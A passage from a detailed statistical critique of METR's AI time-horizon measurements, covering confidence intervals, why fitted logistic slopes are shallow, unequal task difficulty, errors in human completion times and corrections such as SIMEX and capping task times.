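Running each agent more often would be much cheaper than writing new tasks, but it would barely narrow the intervals, because an agent's runs at the same task usually agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that runs were unanimous 83 percent of the time, against about 60 percent expected. That gap understates the problem, because much of the 60 percent comes from very easy and very hard tasks, where runs would mostly agree anyway. Near the horizon, where the success rate is about half, six independent runs would all agree only 3 percent of the time, but in METR's GPT-5 example they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

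If the outcomes of two runs at the same task have correlation ρ, then r runs are worth

$$\frac{r}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For an agent that follows the GPT-5 pattern, with an even chance at the mixed third of tasks, ρ is 2/3. Six runs at a task are then worth 1.4 independent runs, and even a hundred are worth only 1.5. Going from six runs to twelve would narrow the interval by about 2 percent on a log scale. Doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29 percent.

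In this example, running each task six times instead of once makes the interval about 15 percent narrower on a log scale. The repeated runs also make it possible to see which tasks an agent solves reliably.

### How much precision the logistic shape adds

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* recalculated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve. At each point on a fine grid of human completion times, the commenter estimated the agent's success rate by local linear regression, which fits a straight line using only results from tasks of similar length. The agent's interval included every time at which the data couldn't rule out a 50 percent success rate. These intervals were a bit wider than METR's, and the growth trend was similar.

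METR's intervals are narrower than they would be if only tasks near the horizon were used, because fitting a logistic curve lets distant tasks help locate the horizon. An agent's results on 15-minute tasks help show where its success rate reaches 50 percent, but only if the curve between the two has the assumed shape. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.8, the idealised suite gives as much information about the horizon as about 95 tasks of exactly that length. Only 30 of the suite's tasks are within a factor of two of the horizon. An interval based on those 30 alone would be nearly 80 percent wider on a log scale, although a local method with a wider window would lose less precision.

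This extra precision disappears if the shape is wrong. For some agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves give estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap refits the same kind of curve every time, so its intervals don't account for uncertainty about the shape. They also leave out errors in the human times.

### Comparing two agents

In each bootstrap draw, a proper comparison of two agents uses the same sampled task families and tasks for both, because agents that attempt the same tasks share some of their errors. It then samples runs for each agent separately, fits both curves, and records the ratio of the first agent's horizon to the second's. After many draws, the middle 95 percent of the ratios form the interval. If the whole interval is above 1, the data support a longer horizon for the first agent. METR publishes its run data, so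 outsiders can make this comparison too.

One can do a rough version of the calculation from the published intervals by assuming that each is symmetrical on a log scale and that the errors in two agents' horizons have a correlation of 0.38, Kwa and colleagues' figure.

| Comparison on Time Horizon 1.1 | Ratio of horizons | Interval if errors are independent | Interval if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
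| GPT-5 to o3 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 4.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to o3 | 2.6 | 1.1 to 6.4 | 1.3 to 5.4 |

The intervals for Opus 4.5 and o3 overlap between 170 and 201 minutes, but the ratio of Opus 4.5's time horizon to o3's is clearly above 1. For GPT-5 and o3, a correlation of 0.38 between the errors is slightly too low to show that the ratio is above 1. A correlation of about 0.6 would be enough, but only a joint bootstrap on the real data can establish whether the errors are that strongly correlated.

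Either way, the intervals are too wide to establish small differences between agents. METR's January note advises readers not to care whether a new agent is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. With the same correlation, METR would need between 9 and 20 times as many tasks to narrow the intervals enough to establish a 20 percent difference between two agents.

### Why the trend is firmer

METR's growth trend benefits in the same way, because an error common to all agents shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Errors that affect only one agent partly average out, since the trend for the original suite is fitted to 17 agents.

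The wide range of the data reduces the uncertainty in the doubling time even more, just as it reduced the effect of the regularisation mistake. Horizons had doubled 13 times by Opus 4.5, so an error of a factor of two at one end changes the total by only one doubling in 13. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. The interval runs from 17 percent below the estimate to 14 percent above it, while the horizons of single agents are uncertain by a factor of about two.

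Doubling times fitted over shorter periods are more sensitive to changes in the task suite. For agents since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the larger suite, with an interval of 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the original suite. This 34-day difference is more notable than the interval suggests, because METR's intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs.

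The trend became steeper because the new suite lowered the horizons of weak agents and raised those of strong ones. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the lower limit of 4.0 minutes on the original suite, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio between the two grew from 16 to 59. Both agents attempt the same tasks, but the weaker agent's horizon depends mostly on the short tasks and the stronger agent's on the long ones. If a suite's short tasks are unusually hard for their length and its long tasks unusually easy, weak agents' horizons come out too short and strong agents' too long, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks its new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

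## Why the fitted slopes are shallow

With a slope β of 0.6, an agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks that take humans three minutes, its success rate doesn't fall to 10% until tasks take humans 76 hours, about 1,500 times as long. With β = 1, the same decline requires tasks only 81 times as long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 0.77 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is ten times shorter, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

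Some of this flatness comes from the tasks themselves. The rest comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to a task suite with gaps, and METR has reason to correct only that part. Errors in the human times also flatten the curves, because they give tasks of different true lengths similar estimated times. Until March 2026, the regularisation mistake flattened the curves slightly more.

### Failures on easy tasks

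The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far below an agent's horizon, because the predicted odds of failure shrink by a factor of 2^β each time the human time halves. But real agents make mistakes on simple tasks. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972 and searched only among buildings completed that year.

METR's March note gives the example of an agent that passes 90 percent of its runs at tasks where the curve predicts 99.9 percent. Each such task adds this to the log-likelihood:

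$$0.9 \ln 0.999 + 0.1 \ln 0.001 = -0.001 - 0.691 = -0.692$$

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the one run in ten that failed. The near-certain prediction does no better than a curve that predicted 50 percent for the same tasks, which would score −0.693.

A flatter curve reduces the penalty. Suppose these tasks take a person five minutes and the agent has a horizon of 12 hours. In the next table, only the slope changes.

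| Slope β | Predicted success at 5 minutes | Log-likelihood per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 99.9% | −0.69 |
| 1.00 | 99.3% | −0.50 |
| 0.60 | 95.2% | −0.35 |
| 0.44 | 90.0% | −0.33 |

Even the correct prediction of 90 percent scores −0.33, so a slope of 0.6 removes most of the avoidable loss. With 20 such tasks and one run at each, the results are about 1,500 times as probable under a prediction of 90 percent as under one of 99.9 percent. A gain that large can outweigh a good deal of inaccuracy elsewhere in the fit.

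#### The test on Claude Opus 4.6

Alex Barry measured the effect in the March note by counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to just over two hours. The two new horizons imply a slope of more than 0.9, up from 0.6. The table compares the two curves, taking the new 80% horizon as 125 minutes.

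| Human time | Real results | All runs below 15 minutes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours. Barry did not change any results on tasks longer than 15 minutes, yet the predicted success rate at 30 hours fell by 13 percentage points.

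A single easy task can strongly affect the fitted slope. If an agent always fails a one-minute task, that task's log-likelihood is 2.03 higher under the flatter curve in the table than under the steeper one. If the agent always passes, the log-likelihood is only 0.017 higher under the steeper curve. At equal weights, one such failure therefore outweighs nearly 120 such successes.

To see why better results can shorten a horizon, it helps to know what the best-fitting curve must satisfy. At the peak of the log-likelihood, the gaps between observed and predicted success balance in two ways:

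$$\sum_i w_i (S_i - p_i) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i w_i (S_i - p_i)\ln t_i = 0$$

Three equally weighted groups of tasks, at 5 minutes, 1 hour and 12 hours, are evenly spaced on the log scale because each is 12 times as long as the one before. If the agent scores 5 percentage points below the curve at 5 minutes, both sums are zero only if it scores 10 points above the curve at 1 hour and 5 points below it at 12 hours. Failures on the easy tasks therefore make the curve too high on the long ones.

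An agent that really passes 45 percent of 12-hour tasks would then appear to have a 12-hour horizon, but with a local slope of 0.6, its true horizon would be about 8.6 hours. Turning the easy failures into successes removes the need for this compromise, so the curve can drop to match the results on long tasks.

The same example suggests why METR found no comparable reduction for other agents. The curve is too low at 1 hour and about right somewhere between 1 and 12 hours. An agent with a horizon of two or three hours has many tasks shorter and longer than that, so changing the slope hardly moves the point where its curve crosses 50 percent. METR likewise attributes the large effect on Opus 4.6 to its being near the edge of the suite. For a much weaker agent, such as GPT-4o with its nine-minute horizon, Barry's change would also erase many failures close to the horizon, which should lengthen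 it.

Barry's change gave Opus 4.6 a perfect record on a large set of tasks, some of which it may be unable to do, so the resulting nine-hour figure is not a corrected estimate. The test shows how much results at one end of the suite can change an estimate at the other end.

#### Where the easy failures are

The single-step SWAA questions are not the main cause of the shallow slopes, which leaves the HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes. In the results that Kwa and colleagues published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 both had SWAA success rates that rounded to 100 percent. METR also found that dropping SWAA changes the horizons by less than 10 percent.

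Anyone with METR's run data can check for this problem by comparing an agent's success rate on these tasks with its fitted curve. If strong agents fail the same short task on every run, its instructions and scoring program are worth checking, because a faulty task flattens every curve for reasons unrelated to the agents' ability. If an agent fails a task on some runs and passes it on others, the cause is more likely to be the agent's unreliability.

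Agents do sometimes fail short tasks, and predictions about short tasks should reflect that. But the influence of these failures on the 50% horizon needs correcting, because an occasional failure on a five-minute task is very weak evidence about whether an agent can do a 12-hour one.

### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

An agent's curve would be shallow if the time humans take on a task predicted its difficulty poorly, even if the agent never made careless mistakes on easy tasks. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and a steep slope of 2 on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. At every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks one fifth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks five times as long.

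| Human time | Easier third | Typical third | Harder third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | >99% | 94% | 39% | 78% |
| 30 minutes | 99% | 80% | 14% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 20% | 1% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 61% | 6% | <1% | 22% |

Within each third, success falls steeply with length. But the three curves fall at different lengths, and their average is close to a logistic curve with a slope of 0.9. The mixture's 50% horizon is still one hour, but its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for typical tasks.

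When difficulty follows a normal distribution, a standard approximation gives the slope of the average curve:

$$\beta \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, b^2 s^2}}$$

Here b is the agent's slope on tasks of equal difficulty, and s is the standard deviation of difficulty at a given length, measured in units of ln t. Moss estimates in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a task one standard deviation harder than average is like an average task 4.7 times as long, so s = ln 4.7 = 1.55. The table gives β for this value of s and two smaller ones.

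| Slope b on equally hard tasks | One standard deviation = factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Infinite | 2.30 | 1.45 | 1.03 |

An agent with an infinite b passes every task below some level of difficulty and fails every task above it. With Moss's spread, even this agent would have a fitted slope of only about 1. Most of METR's slopes are therefore about as shallow as unequal tasks would make them. A shallow slope need not mean that an agent's chance of making a fatal mistake builds up gradually during a task.

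#### The evidence for unequal difficulty

In the data of Kwa and colleagues, agents tended to do better or worse than their fitted curves predicted on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 between their departures from the curves. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, these departures would be uncorrelated. The raw success rates had a correlation of 0.71, but much of that arises because all agents do worse on longer tasks.

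A correlation of 0.38 is good evidence that some tasks are harder for agents in general than their human times suggest. It also leaves a lot of variation that agents do not share, since one agent may happen to be good at a task that another fails. This unshared variation also flattens an agent's curve.

The correlation has two weaknesses as a measure of unequal difficulty. First, Kwa and colleagues divided each departure by the predicted success rate. The result can be as high as 19 if the prediction is 5 percent, but only about 0.05 if the prediction is 95 percent, so successes on tasks that agents were expected to fail dominate the correlation. Second, a wrong human time would produce the same pattern, because a task that really takes two hours but is listed at 20 minutes will look surprisingly hard for every agent. To separate unequal difficulty from errors in the human times, one could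 repeat the calculation using only tasks that several people had completed under timed conditions.

Some of the differences have recognisable causes. Kwa and colleagues report that two of the hardest tasks for their length involve guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess carries a penalty. They also scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 features such as irreversible mistakes, a limited resource or no means of checking an answer. Each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. The score explained a quarter of the variation in the gaps between actual and predicted success rates. That probably overstates the importance of messiness, because they chose features they expected to give agents trouble.

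Messiness also steepens the slope. Longer tasks tend to be messier, so success falls faster with human time than it would if all tasks were equally messy. The fitted slope reflects both this steepening and the flattening caused by differences in messiness among tasks of the same length.

In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues changed a task in a way that raised both the time people needed and the agent's success rate. The original task was to find a fact in the "AR report", a document stored among a set of folders, and people took 24 minutes. The researchers then gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped naming the report in the instructions. People now took 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 percent. Its fitted curve predicts a fall from 59 to 44 percent.

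In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly. The experiment used only about a hundred runs, so part of the rise may be luck, but the change clearly made the task harder for people without making it harder for the agent.

Nguyen and Fithian split a task's difficulty into a part that human time predicts and a part it doesn't, and compare how much each varies. If the two parts varied equally, human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. They judge human time to be a good predictor over the whole suite, although difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A good predictor by this standard still leaves a wide spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

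#### Why this flattening should stay

This flattening is right for predicting success on a random task of a given length, the marginal reading that Moss, Kwa and Barry all favour. METR therefore wants to remove the flattening caused by errors in the human times but keep the part caused by real differences in difficulty.

Unequal difficulty can't easily explain why some agents have much flatter curves than others. All the agents in Time Horizon 1.1 face the same tasks, yet the implied slope is 0.60 for Opus 4.6 and 0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Moss's spread, the formula would require slopes of about 0.7 and 2.6 on equally hard tasks. Sampling error could explain part of the gap, and the spread may matter more at some lengths than others, but a difference this large suggests that something else has flattened the curve for Opus 4.6.

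### The jump between seconds and minutes

METR's suite combines two kinds of short task that have little in common, and Kwa and colleagues report sharply different success rates for them.

| Agent | SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 97% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

HCAST tasks are much longer, so we should expect a large difference. But length probably doesn't explain all of it for GPT-3.5. A curve with a slope of 1 that predicts 95 percent success at ten seconds still predicts 44 percent at four minutes and 10 percent at half an hour, but GPT-3.5 passed 1 percent of its HCAST runs overall.

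An HCAST task also requires an agent to issue commands in the right format, read files and submit its work, and GPT-3 often couldn't follow the format even with instructions. The jump is more striking because the human times for short HCAST tasks include time spent getting oriented, so these tasks should be easy for their length.

The jump makes the curve steeper for weak agents, because they pass nearly every SWAA task and fail nearly every HCAST task. For strong agents, the SWAA results hardly affect the slope, because any plausible curve already predicts that they will pass. But some HCAST tasks take people only a few minutes, and strong agents can fail them for reasons that never arise in a SWAA question. These count as failures on easy tasks, which flatten the curve in the way Barry's test demonstrates.

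This effect is an artefact of combining two sources. One could check this by fitting an agent's curve to HCAST and RE-Bench alone, extending it down to a few seconds, and seeing whether the SWAA results lie above it. It would be better to write tasks that take between 30 seconds and four minutes and use the same environment as HCAST. An agent's success rate on these tasks would show whether the drop comes from the extra time or the change of format.

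### Too few tasks at the long end

A curve that is too flat predicts too much success on tasks far beyond an agent's horizon. If the suite includes such tasks and the agent fails them, the log-likelihood penalizes the flat curve. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so this penalty is small for the strongest agents.

The earlier agent with a 12-hour horizon passes 90 percent of its runs at five-minute tasks, and each of those tasks favours a slope of 0.6 over a slope of 1 by 0.16 in log-likelihood. If the suite also had 180-hour tasks, 15 times the horizon, and the agent failed them all, each would favour the steeper curve by 0.12, because the flatter curve predicts 16 percent success at that length and the steeper one 6 percent. Four of these long tasks would roughly offset three five-minute tasks.

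The suite's tasks run up to about 30 hours, which is 15 times the horizon of an agent with a two-hour horizon. The eight-hour tasks also help constrain the right-hand end of that agent's curve. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the suite has no tasks longer than about two and a half times the horizon.

The shortage of long tasks and the failures on short ones therefore reinforce each other. According to METR's March note, easy failures have an especially pronounced effect because the right-hand tail of the curve is barely constrained. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives Opus 4.6 an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task.

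Claude Opus 4.5's implied slope rose from 0.58 to 0.68 on the larger suite. One would expect a rise if long tasks hold the curve down, but METR also changed many shorter tasks.

The existing data allow a cleaner test. One could take an agent with a horizon of about two hours, delete every task longer than five hours, and fit the curve again. Like Opus 4.6, the agent would then have no tasks longer than two and a half times its horizon. If its slope becomes shallower and its horizon longer, the missing tasks are at least part of the cause. Repeating this for several agents would show how large the error tends to be.

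The lasting remedy is to add longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update does this, but the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Unless those estimates are badly wrong, models' failures on the new tasks should still keep the fitted curve low for long tasks.

### Which horizons come out too long or too short

Any artificial flattening distorts horizons in the same way as the regularisation mistake. Horizons to the left of the point where the flattened curve crosses the correct one come out too short, and those to the right come out too long.

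The crossing point tends to lie where the suite has many informative tasks, and strong agents succeed more often there than weak ones. The next table shows the effect of flattening a curve from β = 1 to β = 0.7 for three agents with different success rates at the crossing point.

| Success rate where the curves cross | Change in 50% horizon | Change in 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (strong agent) | +44% | −21% |
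| 50% (middling agent) | none | −45% |
| 30% (weak agent) | −30% | −62% |

For the strong agent, the success rate is still above 50 percent at the task length where the curves cross. Beyond that length the flatter curve falls more slowly, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length and the 50% horizon increases. The 80% horizon decreases because success is 80 percent at a length shorter than the crossing point, where the flatter curve is too low. The two curves for Opus 4.6 follow this pattern, since they cross at a success rate of about 61 percent.

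Flattening lengthens both the 50% and 80% horizons when an agent is strong enough to pass more than 80% of tasks at the crossing point. No agent in Barry's March analysis seems to have been that strong relative to the suite, but agents eventually will be if METR doesn't extend it.

None of this applies to flattening caused by unequal difficulty, because the flatter curve is then the correct one.

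## Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats every human time as exact. If the table lists a task at eight hours but people take two, the fit counts each success on it as evidence about eight-hour work. These errors flatten the success curve even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

### How large the errors are

In METR's March note, Alex Barry measured the errors separately for timed and estimated tasks. For timed tasks, Barry compared successful attempts at the same task, treating each attempt's time as the task's true time multiplied by a random factor. About 80 percent of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true time. For estimates, Barry used tasks where a researcher had written down an estimate before anyone was timed completing the task. About 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

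Barry assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution on the log scale. Averaging n attempts divides their standard deviation by √n.

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of the error in ln t | 80% of times fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean of two attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean of four attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

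Averaging has limited benefit for most tasks because few human times are available. Nguyen and Fithian say a task typically has about four attempts, but the average excludes failed ones, and Kwa told Moss that METR often has two or fewer timed attempts per task.

The normal distribution is only roughly right. Korenblit, a data science student who modelled the individual attempts in METR's public files, found more extreme values than it implies, especially on the slow side. Most human times would then be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests, and a few would be much less accurate. The estimates may also be less accurate than Barry's figure implies. In an earlier comment, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks, only 60 percent were within a factor of three, whereas a standard deviation of 1.05 implies 70 percent. Korenblit tried the larger error and found that the results changed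 little.

METR relies most on estimates for the longest tasks, where timing people is hardest. In Time Horizon 1.1, 29 percent of all human times are estimates, compared with 84 percent of those for tasks of eight hours or more. In the original suite, eight of the 14 longest tasks (57 percent) had estimated times. Five of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured times, but these may be the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, for which METR set eight hours in advance as a time limit.

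Barry has expressed surprise that critics of the time horizon say so little about the estimated tasks, since the problem will grow as tasks get longer. The factor of four also comes only from tasks that somebody has finished, because the other estimates have no actual time to be compared with.

### How errors flatten the curve

Suppose an agent has a true 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope β of 1. It attempts 400 tasks, 100 at each of four true human times: 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. At each length, the recorded human time is correct for half the tasks, four times too long for a quarter, and four times too short for the other quarter.

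| Listed human time | Number of tasks | Success on these tasks | Success on tasks that really take this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 25 | 98% | >99% |
| 7.5 minutes | 75 | 97% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 100 | 92% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 100 | 76% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 75 | 60% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25 | 50% | 20% |

The tasks listed at two hours include 25 that really take eight hours and 25 that take half an hour. Compared with its success rate on true two-hour tasks, the agent's rate is 30 points lower on the eight-hour tasks but only 14 points higher on the half-hour tasks, so the average falls from 80 to 76 percent. All 25 tasks listed at 32 hours really take eight hours, and the agent passes half of them.

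An unweighted logistic fit to the exact human times would recover the eight-hour 50% horizon and the slope of 1. The same fit to the listed times gives a slope of 0.63, a 50% horizon of 17 hours and an 80% horizon of 114 minutes instead of 120.

Part of this flattening would happen in any suite. An error in a task's human time affects the fit in the same way as the task being unusually hard or easy for its length, so the previous section's formula for unequal difficulty applies. If tasks are spread evenly over a wide range, errors as large as those in METR's estimates lower a slope of 1 to 0.84. Errors as large as those in single timed attempts lower it to 0.90, or to 0.97 with four attempts per task. For an agent in the middle of such a suite, the 50% horizon doesn't change, but at a slope of 0.84 the 80% horizon is about a quarter too short.

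The rest comes from the longest tasks in the suite. A task can be listed among them because it is really long or because someone overestimated its time, and the suite has no even longer tasks whose underestimates could balance the overestimates. Barry therefore thinks the times for most of METR's longest tasks are probably overestimated. Overestimated times make agents' success rates on very long tasks look too high, which raises the right-hand end of the curve and lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest agents.

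The example exaggerates the effect because it gives every task an error about as large as those in METR's estimates. The effect should be in the same direction in METR's data.

As with the regularisation mistake, resampling can't reveal this bias, because each task takes its listed time with it into every bootstrap draw.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

Nobody can refit METR's data with the true human times. Barry instead used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), a statistical method that measures how much extra noise changes a result and then extends the trend backwards to zero noise. It has four steps:

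1. Set the size of the existing errors. Barry used the standard deviations in the first table above and assumed no error for SWAA tasks, which METR timed differently and which hardly affect the results.
2. Multiply each human time by a further random factor. The variance of this extra noise is λ times the variance of the existing errors, so λ = 1 doubles the total.
3. Refit the agent's curve. Barry did this for 200 noisy datasets at each value of λ.
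4. Fit a trend through the resulting horizons and read it off at λ = −1, where the error variance would be zero.

For the last step, Barry assumed an exponential trend:

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{k\lambda} \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(-1) = h(0)\,e^{-k}$$

Here h(0) is the horizon from the real data and k measures how strongly noise affects it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result implies k is about 0.45. Doubling the error variance would lengthen its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nearly 19. Removing the errors would shorten the 50% horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and lengthen the 80% horizon by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

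When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95 percent of the simulated 50% horizons ranged from unchanged to 150 percent higher. METR's actual human times contain just one set of errors, and nobody knows where in that range their effect falls. The right correction is zero if those errors had no effect on the horizon, and a cut of 60 percent, to 4 hours 48 minutes, if they multiplied it by 2.5. The March note therefore says that METR can't rule out any correction from 0 to 60 percent for the leading agents.

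For agents before Opus 4.5, SIMEX hardly changes the 50% horizons, presumably because the suite has many tasks longer than those horizons. It raises 80% horizons more consistently. Barry suggests an increase of perhaps 20 percent, with a possible range of 0 to 50 percent.

Barry also repeated the calculation for Opus 4.6 under other assumptions. If all agents share one slope, correcting for noise lowers the 50% horizon by only 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that noise lengthens the horizon mostly by flattening the agent's own slope, which a shared slope largely prevents. Fitting the usual curve to only METR's private tasks gives a corrected horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the 5.3-hour lower end of the interval that Cotra reported for Opus 4.6.

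SIMEX assumes that the exponential trend continues from λ = 0 to −1, but the simulations can't test this because they all have λ of zero or more. The method also needs the size and shape of the errors in advance, and Korenblit's extreme values suggest that Barry's assumed shape is not quite right. It can fail completely, as it did for the flexible curves that never crossed 50 percent and so gave no horizon to extrapolate. SIMEX corrects only for random errors. If researchers overestimated the time for every long task by half, adding random noise would not reveal it.

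### Capping human times at eight hours

In a second, much simpler check, Barry capped every human time at eight hours and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by 10 to 15 percent, which would put Opus 4.6's at a little over ten hours. Older agents' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less.

The eight-hour cap is meant to be conservative, because Barry has good reason to think that several tasks actually take eight hours or more. Counting a 30-hour task as an eight-hour one shortens horizons even if METR's times are right. Some agents still had 50% horizons above eight hours with the cap, and Barry concludes that gross overestimates of the longest task times did not produce the long horizons.

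That conclusion is reasonable, but the cap doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six. In the 400-task example, no task really takes longer than eight hours and the true 50% horizon is eight hours, but the cap would only lower the estimate from 17 hours to about 11. A capped horizon above eight hours is also an extrapolation, since the table no longer contains any longer tasks.

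### Errors that push in one direction

If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the slopes would be unchanged. Several of METR's choices bias the times upward or downward.

| Choice | Effect on human times | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only successful attempts | Too short, especially for long tasks | Too short |
| Geometric instead of ordinary average | About 20% lower | About 20% lower |
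| Contractors new to the project | Too long for someone who knows the project | Too long by that standard |
| Contractors more skilled than the average engineer | Too short for the average engineer | Too short by that standard |

Leaving out failed attempts can make the human times much lower. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and two give up after 6 hours. METR's method uses only the successes and gives √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours. But if the two who gave up would have needed more than 6 hours, the median person needs at least 4.5 hours. Survival analysis, a set of methods for data in which some people stop before the event of interest, would use the failures in this way. METR acknowledges in its January note that doing so would increase the human times. Another approach is to divide the total hours spent by the number of successes. This gives 18.5/2 =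 9.25 hours, the time an employer would pay for per finished task.

Neither adjustment is clearly right for METR's data, because some people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by computing a 50% horizon for the contractors. The result was about 1.5 hours, well below the eight hours or so that one might expect, given that METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low.

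METR's use of geometric means is more a matter of definition than an error. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25 percent higher, which also fits Barry's measurements. With a standard deviation of 0.78, the ordinary average should exceed the geometric mean by about 22 percent for three attempts and about 26 percent for four. Using ordinary averages would lengthen horizons by about as much. A geometric mean describes a typical attempt, while an ordinary average is more useful to someone paying by the hour.

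Whether the contractors' skill makes the human times too long or too short depends on whom the agent might replace. METR says on its results page that its times probably overestimate how long experts take, because its contractors lack context. Top engineers would be faster still. But Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times too short for an average engineer.

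For the longest tasks, leaving out failed attempts makes the human times too short, while random error makes them too long, so the direction of the net error is unclear. Leaving out failures directly affects only timed tasks, which are a small minority at this length. This favours Barry's view that the times are too long. However, researchers based some estimates on the times of successful attempts at similar tasks, and those estimates would also be biased downward.

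### Why random noise hardly moved the trend

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested how random errors in the human times affect the projected date at which AI reaches a one-month horizon. They multiplied every human time by a random factor based on the observed variation between attempts, then refitted everything. Over 10,000 repetitions, the noise had little effect on the projected date.

This is the same kind of simulation as in SIMEX, but it measured the effect on the growth trend instead of on one agent's horizon. Independent errors partly cancel across 170 tasks, and the remaining error mostly shifts the level of the trend line, which has little effect on a forecast. Halving every horizon would delay the forecast date for a one-month horizon by one doubling, or 0.6 years. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues calculate that a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. The best agent's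 horizon in 2025 was also well short of the longest tasks in the suite, where noise now distorts estimates most.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found one in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose fix times annotators had estimated. The estimates for the easiest group correspond to about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of these tasks, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. For issues estimated at one to four hours, the two timed attempts agreed well with the estimates.

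As a result, weak agents' horizons came out much too short by the contractors' standard.

| Agent | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 50% horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The fitted doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 agents on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but Kwa and colleagues think underestimated human times for the easy SWE-bench Verified tasks make its trend steeper.

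Kwa argues in the January note that METR's long-run trend is less vulnerable to errors in the human times, because the tasks cover such a wide range of times that even errors related to task length would not change the overall doubling time much. But Kwa also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low.

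The correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changes the horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year earlier. The increase between the two models would therefore be 2.9 doublings instead of 3.6, making the doubling time for that year about 22 percent longer.

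## Other curves and how well they predict

The bootstrap cannot test whether the logistic curve has the right shape, because every refit uses the same shape. Checking how closely a curve follows the data used to fit it is also a weak test, since a flexible enough curve can follow almost any data. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means fitting the curve to some of the results and checking how well it predicts the rest.

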